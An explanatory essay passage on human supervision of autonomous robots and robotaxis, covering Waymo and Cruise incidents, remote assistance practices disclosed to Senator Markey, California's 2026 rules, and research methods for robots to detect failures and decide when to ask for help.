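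A growing fleet also encounters more kinds of situations, because each new city has its own roads, weather and habits. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (August 2026) reported that as Waymo expanded to 15 US cities, its cars kept getting into unexpected situations they had "no script to handle". A company can reduce its failures per mile and still have more failures in total, and more varied ones, if it adds miles and cities fast enough.

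Cars in a fleet also tend to make the same mistakes because they run the same software. If 100 people drive up to a badly marked closure, a few may misread it, each for their own reasons, but the fleet's cars may all misread it. This would explain why five of the Phoenix events happened on one day and three cars entered the same closure near Burlingame.

In principle, shared software is also an advantage. Once one car has encountered a road closure, the operator can warn all the others, much as Woowa Brothers updates its robots' maps. How much this helps depends on how quickly a person or program recognises that the first car has made a mistake.

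### Is rarity an excuse?

Engineers often call a situation rare when they did not foresee it or when they have little data on it. Those are different excuses, and a situation can be infrequent without either being true.

The designers of the Cruise car have a good defense, because the accident was an unusual combination of ordinary events. Drivers hit pedestrians, pedestrians fall, and cars pull over after collisions. The number of possible combinations grows very quickly, and 100 ordinary conditions can form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three. No team can write a separate response for each, though after the accident it is easy to pick out the one that mattered.

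But the designers could have used a more general rule that didn't require predicting this particular accident, such as staying put after any collision with a person until the software or a human has established where that person is. A stationary car can block an ambulance or cause another crash, but the rule covers many combinations of events that nobody has thought of. I find this the stronger argument, because the car only had to stay still until the pedestrian was located, whether or not the software could work out how she had got there.

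Developers have much less excuse for not foreseeing roadworks. The Phoenix closures were planned, and road crews put up signs because drivers may not know about them. Pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk are equally foreseeable, yet the software in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 made no allowance for them. School buses with their stop signs out are just as foreseeable, and they were the subject of an earlier Waymo recall described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

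Waymo's designers could more reasonably blame a lack of data. Freeway closures differ in their signs, cones and lane layouts, and a car may pass thousands of open ramps for every closed one. The autumn incidents lend this some support, because cars still drove into a closure after Waymo had identified the problem and updated its software to deal with it. Identifying a situation in advance is evidently not enough to make a car handle it reliably.

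The police incident is similar. In a 2012 talk, Sebastian Thrun named a policeman stopping traffic as a hard case, and fourteen years later a Waymo car tried to drive round a police traffic break. The problem seems to have been foreseen, though it is still difficult.

A lack of data is a better excuse for a car's mistake than for the decision to send the car there. A company that knows its cars handle closures badly can keep them off freeways, or off the stretches where work is planned, as Waymo did for a time in May. This reduces revenue and makes some trips slower, but it doesn't require modeling every arrangement of cones. The lack of data might excuse the first incursions in April, but it is a poor excuse for those in the autumn, when the company had enough evidence of this exact failure to warrant a recall and its cars were driving on freeways without anyone on board to stop them.

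## What forms does human supervision take?

People were supervising the driverless Waymo cars that drove into a freeway closure in the autumn of 2026, but none of them was watching the road, ready to brake. Waymo's managers had chosen which roads the cars could use, remote staff were available to respond to the cars' requests for guidance, and California's regulators could restrict the service afterwards.

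What a supervisor can prevent depends heavily on when they act. The table lists the main forms of supervision by when the supervision happens, with four questions about each.

| Form | Who must notice the problem? | How much time is there? | What can the person see? | What if no help comes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on place, time and weather | Designers, managers or officials | Usually days to months | Maps, forecasts, past incidents | The robot works in conditions it may handle badly |
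| Checking a plan in advance | Planners | Hours | Earlier images, maps, simulations | The robot waits for a plan |
| Approving each manoeuvre | The robot flags the decision; the person must spot a bad proposal | As long as the robot can safely wait | The robot's sensor data and its proposal | The robot stays where it is |
| Watching, with power to override | The person | Often a second or two | The whole scene, if on board | The robot carries on |
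| Answering the robot's questions | The robot | Seconds to minutes | Camera images and the robot's question | The robot solves the problem itself or enters a fallback state |
| Remote driving | The robot or remote staff | Fractions of a second when moving fast | Slightly delayed video | The robot stays put until someone reaches it |
| Physical help | The robot or a passer-by | Usually minutes | The robot and its surroundings, but not its plan | The robot waits for staff |
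| Review afterwards | Investigators, police, staff or the public | Days to months | Logs, video and reports | The fault remains in every robot with the same software |

People supervise most robots in several of these ways. A robotaxi, for example, has limits on where it can drive, remote staff who answer its queries, and engineers who review its mistakes.

### Before the robot moves

Limits are useful because people can set them without working out exactly how the robot would fail, but only if they can describe the danger as a place, a time or a type of weather.

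Officials can also change the limits while robots are working. *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), an announcement by the California DMV, explains that local emergency officials can now declare a temporary no-go zone around an incident. A company has two minutes from receiving the message to direct its cars out of the zone. This means the cars can avoid a hazard such as a burning building without having to recognise it themselves.

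On Mars, people have to check most of the plan in advance because of the signal delay. With a delay of twelve and a half minutes each way, a driver who moved a rover one metre at a time and waited for a picture after each step could cover at most about 29 metres in twelve hours, whereas Perseverance has driven 412 metres in a day.

Rover teams therefore normally follow a daily cycle:

1. Towards the end of a Martian day, the rover sends images and measurements to Earth through spacecraft in orbit.
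2. Engineers check the rover's condition, and scientists choose what to study next.
3. Drivers use the images to plan a route and mark areas to avoid.
4. The team turns the plan into commands, tests them in simulation and reviews them.
5. The rover receives the commands, usually in the Martian morning, and carries them out alone.

A Martian day is about 40 minutes longer than an Earth day, so the best time for planning keeps shifting. When the images arrive too late to plan the next day, the team may prepare several days of work at once.

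The daily planning cycle gives people hours to find a mistake, but they see the ground only from where the rover stood the day before. More time would not have shown Opportunity's planners how soft the sand was. If new commands don't arrive, the rover can stay where it is, which is usually safe.

### While the robot is working

A person can supervise a robot by approving each manoeuvre, which corresponds to what Basich and colleagues call verified autonomy. For example, if a Motional robotaxi meets unusual traffic controls at a pickup point, it stops, describes the situation to remote staff and proposes a plan. They can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes to get past the blockage. The staff have time to think because the car is stationary, but the car must first recognise that it should refer the decision to them.

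A person who watches continuously does not depend on the robot in this way. Under the California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the state's 2026 testing rules, a test driver sits in the driver's seat, monitors both the road and the car, and must be able to take over immediately. If the car misses a closure sign, the driver may still see it.

But this requires one attentive person per car, who may have very little time to react. At 30 miles per hour, a car travels about 13 metres every second, so if the driver takes a second and a half to realise that it isn't going to stop, it has gone 20 metres before braking begins. Inaction also counts as approval, because the car continues unless the driver intervenes.

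Companies often start in a new city with a human supervisor in each car and later remove them. Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026) reports that Waymo planned to begin testing in Germany with specialist drivers at the wheel. In the US, Waymo was preparing to remove the human supervisors from its cars in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver (Holt, *Waymo will soon go fully autonomous in four more cities*, 2026). Once the drivers leave, the cars depend much more on requests for help.

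Li puts robots that ask for help at the top of a four-level scale of supervised autonomy. These robots no longer need intensive supervision and consult human experts when they judge it necessary. This saves a lot of labour, since one person can serve many robots if they rarely need help at the same time.

Some robots need physical help more than advice. The armless CoBots ask people to load them and to press lift buttons, and the STRANDS robots relied on passers-by for a push. These helpers need no training and are already there, but they have no duty to help, and there may be nobody in a corridor at night. Bystanders can also hinder a robot. In 2023 activists immobilised self-driving cars by putting traffic cones on their hoods, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

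### A robot that must ask is protected only against problems it notices

Suppose that a robot notices a share d of the dangerous situations it meets and asks for help in all of them, and that people resolve a share h of those. If it has no other protection, the share that remains dangerous is

1 − d × h

Suppose, for illustration, that the robot asks for help in 95 percent of dangerous situations (d) and the person resolves 90 percent of those (h). Then 14.5 percent of the dangerous situations remain. If the company hires better staff and h rises to 100 percent, 5 percent still remain, because the robot never asked about them. More staff and faster connections can't reduce that figure, which falls only if the robot notices more dangerous situations or a person notices them without being asked.

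For example, the Waymo cars that failed to detect freeway closure signs had no basis for requesting help interpreting them, even if an expert could have answered within seconds.

A robot can ask for help more often as a precaution. Waymo's cars sometimes request advice even when they could confidently proceed. This helps in doubtful cases but creates more work for the staff, and it does nothing when the software confidently misreads a situation.

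Another solution is to let other people contact the remote staff. Passengers in a Tesla robotaxi, for example, can request help. Since July 2026, California has required companies to run a dedicated telephone line for emergency officials and answer it within 30 seconds, according to the California State Assembly. The rules also require remote staff to be able to bring a car to a controlled stop. A firefighter who sees a robotaxi heading for a hose can therefore report a problem that the car has missed, although 30 seconds is much too long to prevent most collisions.

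### Remote assistance and remote driving

California's rules distinguish remote assistance from remote driving. In **remote assistance**, a person at a distance gives the vehicle information or advice so that it can continue its trip, or tells it to move to a safe stop. In **remote driving**, that person performs some or all of the driving in real time, including steering and braking. After companies objected to the draft definitions, the California DMV changed them to match those of SAE International, an engineering standards body, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*.

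Waymo's *Advice, not control* (February 2026) reports that about 70 remote assistance agents are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. According to the company, the agents respond to requests rather than monitoring the cars continuously, and the car decides whether to use their advice.

That is about 43 cars per agent, although not all of the cars are on the road at once. Waymo's figures can also be used to check its claim that nobody drives the cars remotely. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work about 706,000 minutes a week, and the cars provide more than 400,000 rides in that time. Even if the agents never paused between requests, they could average no more than about 1.8 minutes per ride, or 11 seconds per mile, so they could not be driving the cars for most of a trip.

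The same figures don't show that requests are rare, because the limit would allow about five per ride if each took 20 seconds of an agent's time.

By October 2026 the fleet had grown to around 4,000 to 4,500 cars, according to the blog post *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026). Dividing this figure by the 70 agents from February would give a misleading number of cars per agent, because Waymo expected to change its staffing as the cars' needs changed.

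The agents' tasks range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. In one example from Waymo, an agent suggested a route but the car waited because it had detected a cyclist about to cross that path. A separate team in the United States handles collisions, talks to the police and arranges towing. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited the programme and confirmed that it followed the industry's guidance on remote assistance. The audit is better evidence than Waymo's description alone, though it doesn't show how often the cars need help.

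### How much does the delay matter?

A signal takes a median of about 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a Waymo car and its American centres, and about 250 milliseconds for centres abroad. A remote driver would face this delay twice, because the video has to reach the driver and the command has to return to the car. At 30 miles per hour, the car would travel about 4 metres during the round trip to an American centre and 6.7 metres for one abroad, not counting the driver's reaction time.

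When a car requests advice, most of the delay comes from the person, who has to look at the scene and choose an answer. Waymo puts the average total at "a matter of seconds". An extra fifth of a second hardly affects a car waiting beside a blocked lane, and a moving car continues to monitor for hazards while it waits for the advice. The delay matters more if the advice is out of date when it arrives and the car cannot detect this.

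The car's ability to reject bad advice is therefore central to the companies' case. It can use its own sensors to check a suggested path for cyclists and walls. But if it requested help because it couldn't interpret the scene, it may have nothing to check the answer against. Investigators found, for example, that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information.

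### What seven companies told Senator Markey

On 3 February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey sent 14 questions about remote assistance to seven companies. Their replies are the most detailed public comparison of how the industry supervises its vehicles. One reply, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), explains that Aurora's driverless trucks request help in situations such as an unusual road closure, and that its staff cannot drive the trucks. Markey's office published his findings in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, which also draws on follow-up questions.

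| Company | Can remote staff drive the vehicle? | One-way delay | Where the staff work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | Not disclosed | Texas and Pennsylvania |
| May Mobility | No | 100–140 ms; 500 ms at worst | Michigan |
| Motional | No | 300 ms to the staff, 80 ms back | Nevada |
| Nuro | No | 200 ms | United States |
| Tesla | Yes, as a last resort | Not disclosed | Texas and California |
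| Waymo | No, but it has an unused tool for moving a stopped car | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad (medians) | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines |
| Zoox | No | 333 ms at worst | United States |

Tesla is the clear exception. According to its reply, its staff can take control only when a car is moving at 2 miles per hour or less, and can then drive it at up to 10. The company reserves this for moving a car out of a bad position after everything else has failed. The speed limit makes delays less dangerous. If the signal's round trip took half a second, the car would travel about 2.2 metres in that time at 10 miles per hour, compared with 6.7 metres at 30.

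Waymo's tool is closer to the boundary between advising a car and controlling it. Waymo's normal service is fairly described as advice, but this tool would give a person much more direct influence over the car's movement. An agent could prompt a car stranded beside the shoulder of a fast road to creep forward at 2 miles per hour, with the steering at a fixed angle. Waymo had never used the tool outside training.

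All the companies say their vehicles stay safe without remote help. Aurora's trucks can pull off the freeway if nobody answers, and Motional's cars move to a safe position and stop if they lose their connection. Markey's office takes such fallbacks as evidence that the vehicles depend on people. They do depend on people to finish some trips, but pulling over when the connection fails also shows that they can do something useful without remote help. Whether the car chooses the right fallback is harder to establish. Waymo designed its cars to pull over after detecting a collision, whether or not a person confirms it, but pulling over made the Cruise accident worse. Waymo's reply does not describe an exception for a pedestrian under the car, though the software may have one.

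Working conditions also differ. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work less than eight hours and take a 10-minute break every 75 minutes. About half of Waymo's agents are in the Philippines and hold Philippine driving licences. Markey's office considers this an unnecessary risk. Waymo replied that it trains them on local US road rules and leaves the most complex tasks to its US team.

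### What the companies did not disclose

None of the seven companies disclosed how often its vehicles receive help. May Mobility argued that companies don't measure this in a standard way, so a comparison could mislead. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and argued that the number of requests is not very informative because its cars resolve the vast majority before anyone answers. That argument supports publishing both the total and the number of requests that people answer, rather than withholding both.

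Motional came closest to describing a trend. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022, and that share has since fallen to about 6 percent. The drop suggests that its cars have become better at getting around obstacles. It doesn't show that they need less help overall, because the share would also fall if requests about other problems had increased.

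Markey also asked about crashes and near misses in which remote assistance played a part. Motional reported none. Waymo and May Mobility treated the details as confidential, and Zoox referred to the crash reports it files with NHTSA. Waymo also declined to share its operating manuals and its rules for how many vehicles an agent may serve, although its public figures give a rough average.

The California rules adopted on 28 April will give the regulator, if not the public, answers to some of these questions. Companies that test or run driverless cars must explain what triggers a request, how quickly staff respond and how the company decides how many people to have on duty. They must also report average and maximum delays, which Aurora and Tesla did not give Markey. The state sided with Waymo on licences, as the DMV confirmed to the California State Assembly that it accepts foreign ones.

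Federal rules are less settled. Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance, and he asked NHTSA to investigate (Axios, *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*). In July the administration was developing requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road (Claims Journal, *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*, 2026). A separate bill proposes national standards to stop the cars from obstructing emergency crews (ABC7 San Francisco, *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis*, 2026). By September NHTSA had asked for comments on an updated framework for automated vehicles, and city transport officials responded in NACTO's *A national AV framework must address the needs of cities* (2026).

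### After something has gone wrong

People who review an incident can catch errors that neither the robot nor its remote staff noticed at the time. Tesla audits a selection of remote sessions every week. May Mobility turns badly handled requests into simulations for training its staff. Motional trains its cars on plans that people have reviewed, so one person's review can help every car in the fleet.

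Regulators need their own information to do this. The California DMV used to collect reports of "disengagements", in which a test car left autonomous mode because of a fault or a safety concern, but dropped them because they mixed serious failures with routine precautions. It now collects reports of system failures, hard braking during tests and driverless cars that become stuck in a traffic lane. But a stuck car counts only if someone has to retrieve it or drive it, so a car that resumes driving after remote advice does not appear in those figures.

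The DMV can also respond more precisely than before. Under its earlier rules, the only penalties were suspending or revoking a company's permit, so when Cruise's cars caused a series of disruptions in August 2023, the DMV had to negotiate a voluntary 50 percent cut in the fleet. Under the 2026 rules, it can limit how many cars a company runs, where, when and how fast they drive, and in what weather, or require a test driver on board. A review can lead to new limits before the next trip, as it did for Waymo in November.

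### Where the car industry's levels fit

SAE's driving levels, numbered 0 to 5, classify how a car and a person divide the driving. At Level 0, the person does all of the sustained driving. At Level 1, the car controls either its steering or its speed, and at Level 2 it controls both. At either level, the driver has to watch the road throughout and be able to override the car.

At Level 3, the car itself monitors the road, and a person must be ready to take over when the car alerts them. Constant human monitoring, which Li describes as a requirement of Level 3, fits Level 2 better. The difference matters because a Level 3 driver may be looking at something else when the car misses a problem. A Level 4 car can reach a safe stop without a person, but only has to work within its operational design domain. A Level 5 car would have no such limit on where it could drive.

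The levels describe what engineers designed the car to do, so they don't always indicate who is supervising it. A company can test a Level 4 car with a driver watching it constantly. The levels also don't measure how often a car needs help to finish a trip. A robotaxi that stopped safely on every journey and waited for advice could still be Level 4, although in Zilberstein's terms it would be semi-autonomous.

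## Can a robot notice that its model no longer fits?

Asking for help protects a robot only in the dangerous situations it recognises. A robot can ask whenever its model predicts a low chance of success. This works for uncertainty that the model can represent, but not for a feature missing from the model, because the prediction can't take that feature into account. In the fog example, the car's model therefore predicts the same chance of success in fog as in clear air.

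More capable software doesn't remove the difficulty. Quartey points out that a robot can handle a wider range of tasks with no assurance that its internal representation still matches reality. To check that, the robot needs evidence besides the prediction itself, such as a second sensor, a record of past errors, a person's reaction or signs of trouble in its own behaviour.

### Predicting where perception will fail

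In **introspective perception**, a second model learns to predict where the first one makes mistakes. Rabiee and Biswas (2019), in *IVOA*, applied this to robots that detect obstacles with stereo vision, which estimates distance by comparing images from two cameras. Their method has three steps:

1. Engineers fit one robot with an accurate depth sensor as well as its cameras.
2. Software compares the two as the robot drives. If the cameras report an obstacle where the depth sensor finds open space, that is a false positive. If they miss a real obstacle, that is a false negative.
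3. The second model learns to predict, from the camera image alone, how likely each kind of error is and where in the image it will occur.

Rabiee and Biswas showed that their method could predict both false and missed obstacles for two different stereo vision systems, without anyone labeling images by hand. A false obstacle makes a robot stop unnecessarily, while a missed one can cause a collision. Because these errors call for different responses, predicting them separately is more useful than giving one failure score for a whole image, as earlier systems did.

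*Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots* (2023) extends the idea to software that maps a place while tracking the camera's position in it. The system learns to predict its errors, using consistency over space and time as the training signal, and uses these predictions to reduce tracking failures. In 2022, Rabiee and colleagues also used predicted perception errors to help a robot choose its path.

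The second model can learn only from errors that the comparison reveals. A depth sensor can show that the cameras missed a post, but not that the floor is slippery. The second model is also approximate, and an image unlike any in its training data may mislead both models.

### Asking when more than one option is plausible

Some doubts come from the instruction. Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, built a system called KnowNo for cases like this:

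1. A language model writes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The language model gives each option a confidence between 0 and 1.
3. The system keeps every option whose confidence reaches a threshold.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

KnowNo sets the threshold by **conformal prediction**, a statistical method that uses past cases with known answers, called calibration cases. Each case gets a score of 1 minus the confidence that the language model gave to the correct option, so a high score means that the model thought the right answer unlikely. With N cases and a permitted error rate of ε, the method sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one in position

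k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. For 99 cases and a 10 percent error rate, k is 100 × 0.9, so the method takes the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.7, KnowNo keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.3. The robot asks if the plastic bowl gets 0.5 and the metal one 0.4, but goes ahead if they get 0.9 and 0.05.

If the new situation comes from the same source as the 99 calibration cases, the method guarantees that the options it keeps will include the correct one at least 90 percent of the time. The new situation's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90 percent chance of being among the lowest 90. The guarantee holds even if the language model's confidence is badly wrong, but the robot then has to ask for help more often.

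The 90 percent is an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected. For one particular set of 99 cases, the true rate could easily be 87 or 93 percent. Ren and colleagues therefore used 400 cases and a stricter threshold, which gave them a 99 percent chance of collecting a set that met their target.

In one experiment, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, some of which the language model did not have. With a target success rate of 75 percent, the robot succeeded in 74 percent of 50 trials, compared with 38 percent when it never asked for help, but it needed help at least once in 92 percent of trials. In a kitchen test with a target of 85 percent, the robot chose a correct plan 87 percent of the time and completed the task 76 percent of the time. The guarantee covers the choice of plan but not its execution.

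Ren and colleagues also tried GPT-3.5, which tended to favour the options labelled D and E. With this model, the robot still met the target but would have needed help in 86 percent of cases instead of 67 percent. Both figures are for language models from 2023, and a robot using a newer one would probably need less help. Researchers still use versions of the method for setting the threshold.

The guarantee's main weakness is that it assumes new situations resemble the calibration cases. If engineers calibrate a robot in offices and then move it to a hospital, the ranking argument no longer applies. Even in the same place, the guarantee limits only the average error rate, so a robot could be wrong every time a rare condition such as fog occurs and still meet its target.

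KnowNo also assumes that the person answers correctly and that the language model receives an accurate description of the scene. If the vision software misses the plastic bowl, the description includes only the metal bowl, and the robot may put the metal bowl in the microwave without asking for help.

### Checking whether any explanation fits

A robot can be sure which of its hypotheses is best even when all of them are bad. Suppose a person pushes a robot's arm, and the robot has two hypotheses about what the person wants. The first gives that push a probability of one in 1,000, and the second gives it one in 100,000. If the robot considered the two equally likely before the push, it is now 99 percent sure of the first, although neither explains the push well.

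Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, developed a check for this. In their example, a person pushes the arm down because they want it to carry cups close to the table, but none of the robot's hypotheses involves the distance to the table. The robot assumes that the probability of a push u is proportional to

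e^(−β·C(u))

Here C(u) is the cost of the resulting movement under a given hypothesis, and β measures how closely the person's actions follow that hypothesis. The person pushes at random if β is 0 and almost always chooses the lowest-cost push if β is very large.

Earlier methods usually fixed β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues have the robot estimate it together with the hypothesis. A high β fits the data when one hypothesis explains the pushes well. If none does, only a low β fits, which is evidence that the robot's list of hypotheses lacks whatever the person cares about. The robot can then give the correction less weight instead of learning something false from it.

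This method comes closer than KnowNo to detecting a missing feature, but a wrong hypothesis may explain a push fairly well by chance, and the robot then mistakes the remaining mismatch for slight clumsiness by the person. Bobu and colleagues expect this to happen more often as the set of hypotheses grows, because a larger set can explain almost any single push. Their experiments also covered only arm movements with a few possible preferences.

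The check also needs a person to have noticed the problem and acted on it. So do overrides, from which a robot can learn where it may act alone. Neither gives warning the first time a robot makes a mistake when nobody is watching.

### Separate handlers for known exceptions

Designers can anticipate some kinds of trouble. In 2019, Svegliato and colleagues proposed a self-driving system with one main decision process for ordinary driving and a separate handler for each known exception. The car keeps estimating which exception, if any, is happening, and switches to the matching handler when its confidence in that estimate is high enough.

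This keeps the main model small, because each exception gets its own small model instead of another feature that doubles the number of states. The remedies the STRANDS robots tried when they got stuck are a simpler version of the same idea.

A handler is useful only if the car identifies the exception correctly. The Cruise car in San Francisco carried out its programmed response to a side impact while a pedestrian was underneath it. A general handler, such as stopping and asking for help, covers more cases, but the robot still has to detect that something is wrong.

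### Failure detectors for learned policies

Most recent work on detection concerns robot arms controlled by neural networks. Many of these networks are **vision-language-action models**, which turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. According to *SAFE* (2025), such models succeed in 80 to 90 percent of attempts at tasks they were trained on, but only 30 to 60 percent at new ones. A failure detector runs alongside the model and raises an alarm when its score passes a threshold. This threshold is usually set by conformal prediction on successful runs.

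Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, trained failure detectors only on successful runs, because nobody can collect examples of every way to fail. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. Random guessing would score 50 percent. The best detector for each test averaged about 76 percent in simulation and 74 percent on real robots.

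The real robots folded towels and wiped up spills. Xu and colleagues then changed the conditions, for example by crumpling the towel and putting a spatula beside it, or using a green towel when the training data had only white and grey ones. With thresholds set on familiar runs, some detectors flagged nearly every successful run under the changed conditions as a failure. Thresholds set on runs from the changed conditions worked better, but setting them requires successful runs in those conditions, and a robot new to the conditions has none. Xu and colleagues noted that many of the flagged successes were slow or jerky, so some of the alarms may have been reasonable.

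The detector in *SAFE* learns from failures too. It uses the values inside the vision-language-action model just before the model turns them into movements. *SAFE* found that these values tend to fall in the same region when the robot is failing, even on different tasks, and trained a small network to recognise that region. Given one failed run and one successful run of simulated tasks it had not encountered before, the detector scored the failed one higher about 78 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for familiar tasks. The small drop is good evidence that some signs of failure carry over to new tasks, but the detector would still rank more than a fifth of such pairs the wrong way round.

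*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) combines two signals, which are how far the model's internal values are from those it had on its training data and whether the robot keeps changing its plan. The model predicts a short sequence of movements, the robot carries out the first few, and the model predicts again, so consecutive predictions overlap. When the robot is doing well, the overlapping parts usually agree.

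Seligmann and colleagues tested this on two models, X-VLA and π0.5, and six real tasks. The results for five of the tasks were:

| Task | X-VLA: failures caught | X-VLA: successes flagged | π0.5: failures caught | π0.5: successes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 52% | 0% | 82% | 14% |
| Drawer | 96% | 7% | 69% | 33% |
| Kitchen | 100% | 14% | 89% | 12% |
| Stack T | 89% | 0% | 66% | 0% |
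| Mixer | 92% | 17% | 33% | 0% |

Both models had trained on these tasks, so the figures do not show how well the detector would work on unfamiliar ones. The figures vary partly because each task's threshold was set from only 20 successful runs. With 20 runs and a permitted false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the KnowNo formula sets the threshold at the highest of the 20 scores, so one unusual run can raise it enough that the detector misses many failures.

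*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested the *SAFE* failure detector on a real robot facing clutter, new objects, different lighting or new tasks. With a model called π0, the detector had an F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct, of 0.41. Raising an alarm on every run would have scored 0.73, because more than half the runs failed, even though a supervisor couldn't use such alarms to tell which runs were failing.

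Rajaprakash and colleagues improved the detector by adding deliberately altered runs, with distracting objects and reworded instructions, to the training and calibration data. The score rose to 0.54, still below the constant alarm's. With a second model, π0-FAST, the score rose from 0.75 to 0.81, just above the constant alarm's 0.77. These figures are averages over nine threshold settings, so a well-chosen threshold might do better. They acknowledge that the detector may still do badly when a change is unlike any they included.

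It is harder to judge how much warning these detectors give. *SAFE* and *VLA-FAIL* measure detection time as a share of the run instead of in seconds. *SAFE* also marked when a person would consider each run to have failed, and found that the detector could raise an alarm early in a run, potentially before that point. In the examples Xu and colleagues describe, the alarm came as the failure happened, for instance when an object slipped out of the gripper. That is soon enough to pick up a dropped object, but too late for a car that has already pulled out. Even with an early warning, a robot needs a safe way to respond. Ingenuity, for example, still had to land after its navigation failed.

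### Why most alarms are false when failures are rare

A lower alarm threshold catches more failures but also interrupts more successful runs. The share of alarms that are real depends on how often the robot fails as well as on the detector.

Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of failures and wrongly flags 5 percent of successful runs, which is better than most of the results above. The table shows how it would perform over 100,000 runs if half of them failed, as in many laboratory tests, and if one in 1,000 failed.

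| | Half of runs fail | One run in 1,000 fails |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 50,000 | 100 |
| Failures caught | 45,000 | 90 |
| Failures missed | 5,000 | 10 |
| Successful runs flagged | 2,500 | 4,995 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 95% | 1.8% |

The same detector goes from being right 19 times out of 20 to being wrong more than 98 percent of the time. As a robot becomes more reliable, a larger share of its requests for help will be needless unless the detector also improves.

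For half the alarms to be real at the lower failure rate, the detector could flag only about one successful run in 1,100. Conformal prediction calibrated on N successful runs cannot guarantee a false-alarm rate below 1/(N + 1), so the engineers would need at least about 1,100 successful runs to set that threshold, instead of 20. The higher threshold would also miss more failures.

Alarms can be worth answering even when most of them are false. With 1.8 percent of alarms real, a person checks about 57 alarms for each failure caught. The checks are worthwhile if a failure costs more than 57 times as much as a check, which is easily true of a crash but probably not of a dropped sponge. It makes sense to set a lower alarm threshold for actions that could injure someone than for the robot's other actions, though none of these detectors considers the cost of a failure.

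### Situations that none of these methods can flag

Any automatic detector computes its score from what the robot has recorded, so two situations that produce the same record get the same score. If a rover's images show the same crust over soft sand and over firm ground, the detector can raise an alarm at both or at neither. More training data doesn't help here, but a new sensor or a cautious rule that applies to both situations might.

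A robot can also do the wrong thing while its behavior looks normal. Seligmann and colleagues note that their detector can miss a robot that confidently stops early or ignores part of its instruction, because its movements are consistent and its internal values look familiar. They suggest adding a model that judges from the images whether the robot has done what the person asked. HUME's checks worked this way but were sometimes wrong.

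Failures are hardest to detect when nobody has labelled them as failures. If engineers record every trip that reaches its destination as a success, they will add trips to the calibration data as successes even when the car soaked pedestrians by driving through puddles at full speed. A detector trained on this data will treat such driving as normal until someone complains and the engineers change the labels.

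## How can a robot learn when to act alone and when to involve a person?

A failure detector raises an alarm once something in the robot's data looks wrong. A robot can also plan for help before a problem occurs, if it has learned from people's responses which actions it may take alone and where.

**Adjustable autonomy** is a robot's ability to change, while it is working, how much it does alone. According to *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior* (2024), the basic scale of autonomy levels dates from 1978, and critics argued in 2013 that separate levels were meaningless at best and dangerous at worst. That criticism is more convincing when a single level describes a whole machine than when it describes one action in one situation.

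In some systems, either the person or the robot can start a change of control. One such system switches control when the robot performs worse than an expert would, and a later version also uses a camera to judge whether the operator is free to help. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) introduced the **competence-aware system**, in which the robot's planner chooses the level of autonomy instead.

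### The three models

A competence-aware system starts with an ordinary domain model, like the one for the car behind the parked truck. Basich and colleagues add two more models to it:

- The **autonomy model** contains the levels of autonomy and the cost of using each one. It also contains an **autonomy profile**, which records the levels that the robot may currently use for each action in each state.
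- The **feedback model** contains the responses a person can give: approval, refusal, override or no response. It estimates how likely each response is, what helping costs the person, and where the robot will end up if the person takes over.

Some limits in the autonomy profile are permanent. For instance, the car might be forbidden to hand control to a drowsy driver or to drive itself through a school zone. Other limits are tentative, and the robot can ask to have them relaxed as it gains experience. Basich and colleagues recommend starting with strict limits where a failure would do serious harm, such as near pedestrians, and looser limits elsewhere.

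The robot usually can't predict at first how the person will respond, so it starts by treating all responses as equally likely. It then updates its estimates from the approvals, refusals and overrides it receives. People give these responses anyway while supervising the robot, so training it takes no extra work from them.

### Choosing an action and a level together

The planner chooses an action together with a level of human involvement, such as "edge out, supervised" or "go, after approval". It also keeps track of the level the robot has just used, because a person who is already watching may respond differently from one who has to look up from a book. With three levels, the fifty states of the truck scene become 150, and the three actions become nine pairs.

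The level changes what is likely to happen next. Let T be the probability, according to the domain model, that an action takes the robot from its current state to a state s′ when it acts alone. Let τ be the probability that it ends up in s′ if the person takes over. The chance of reaching s′ is then:

| Level | Chance of reaching s′ |
|---|---|
| No autonomy | τ |
| Verified autonomy | P(approval) × T, plus P(refusal) if s′ is the current state |
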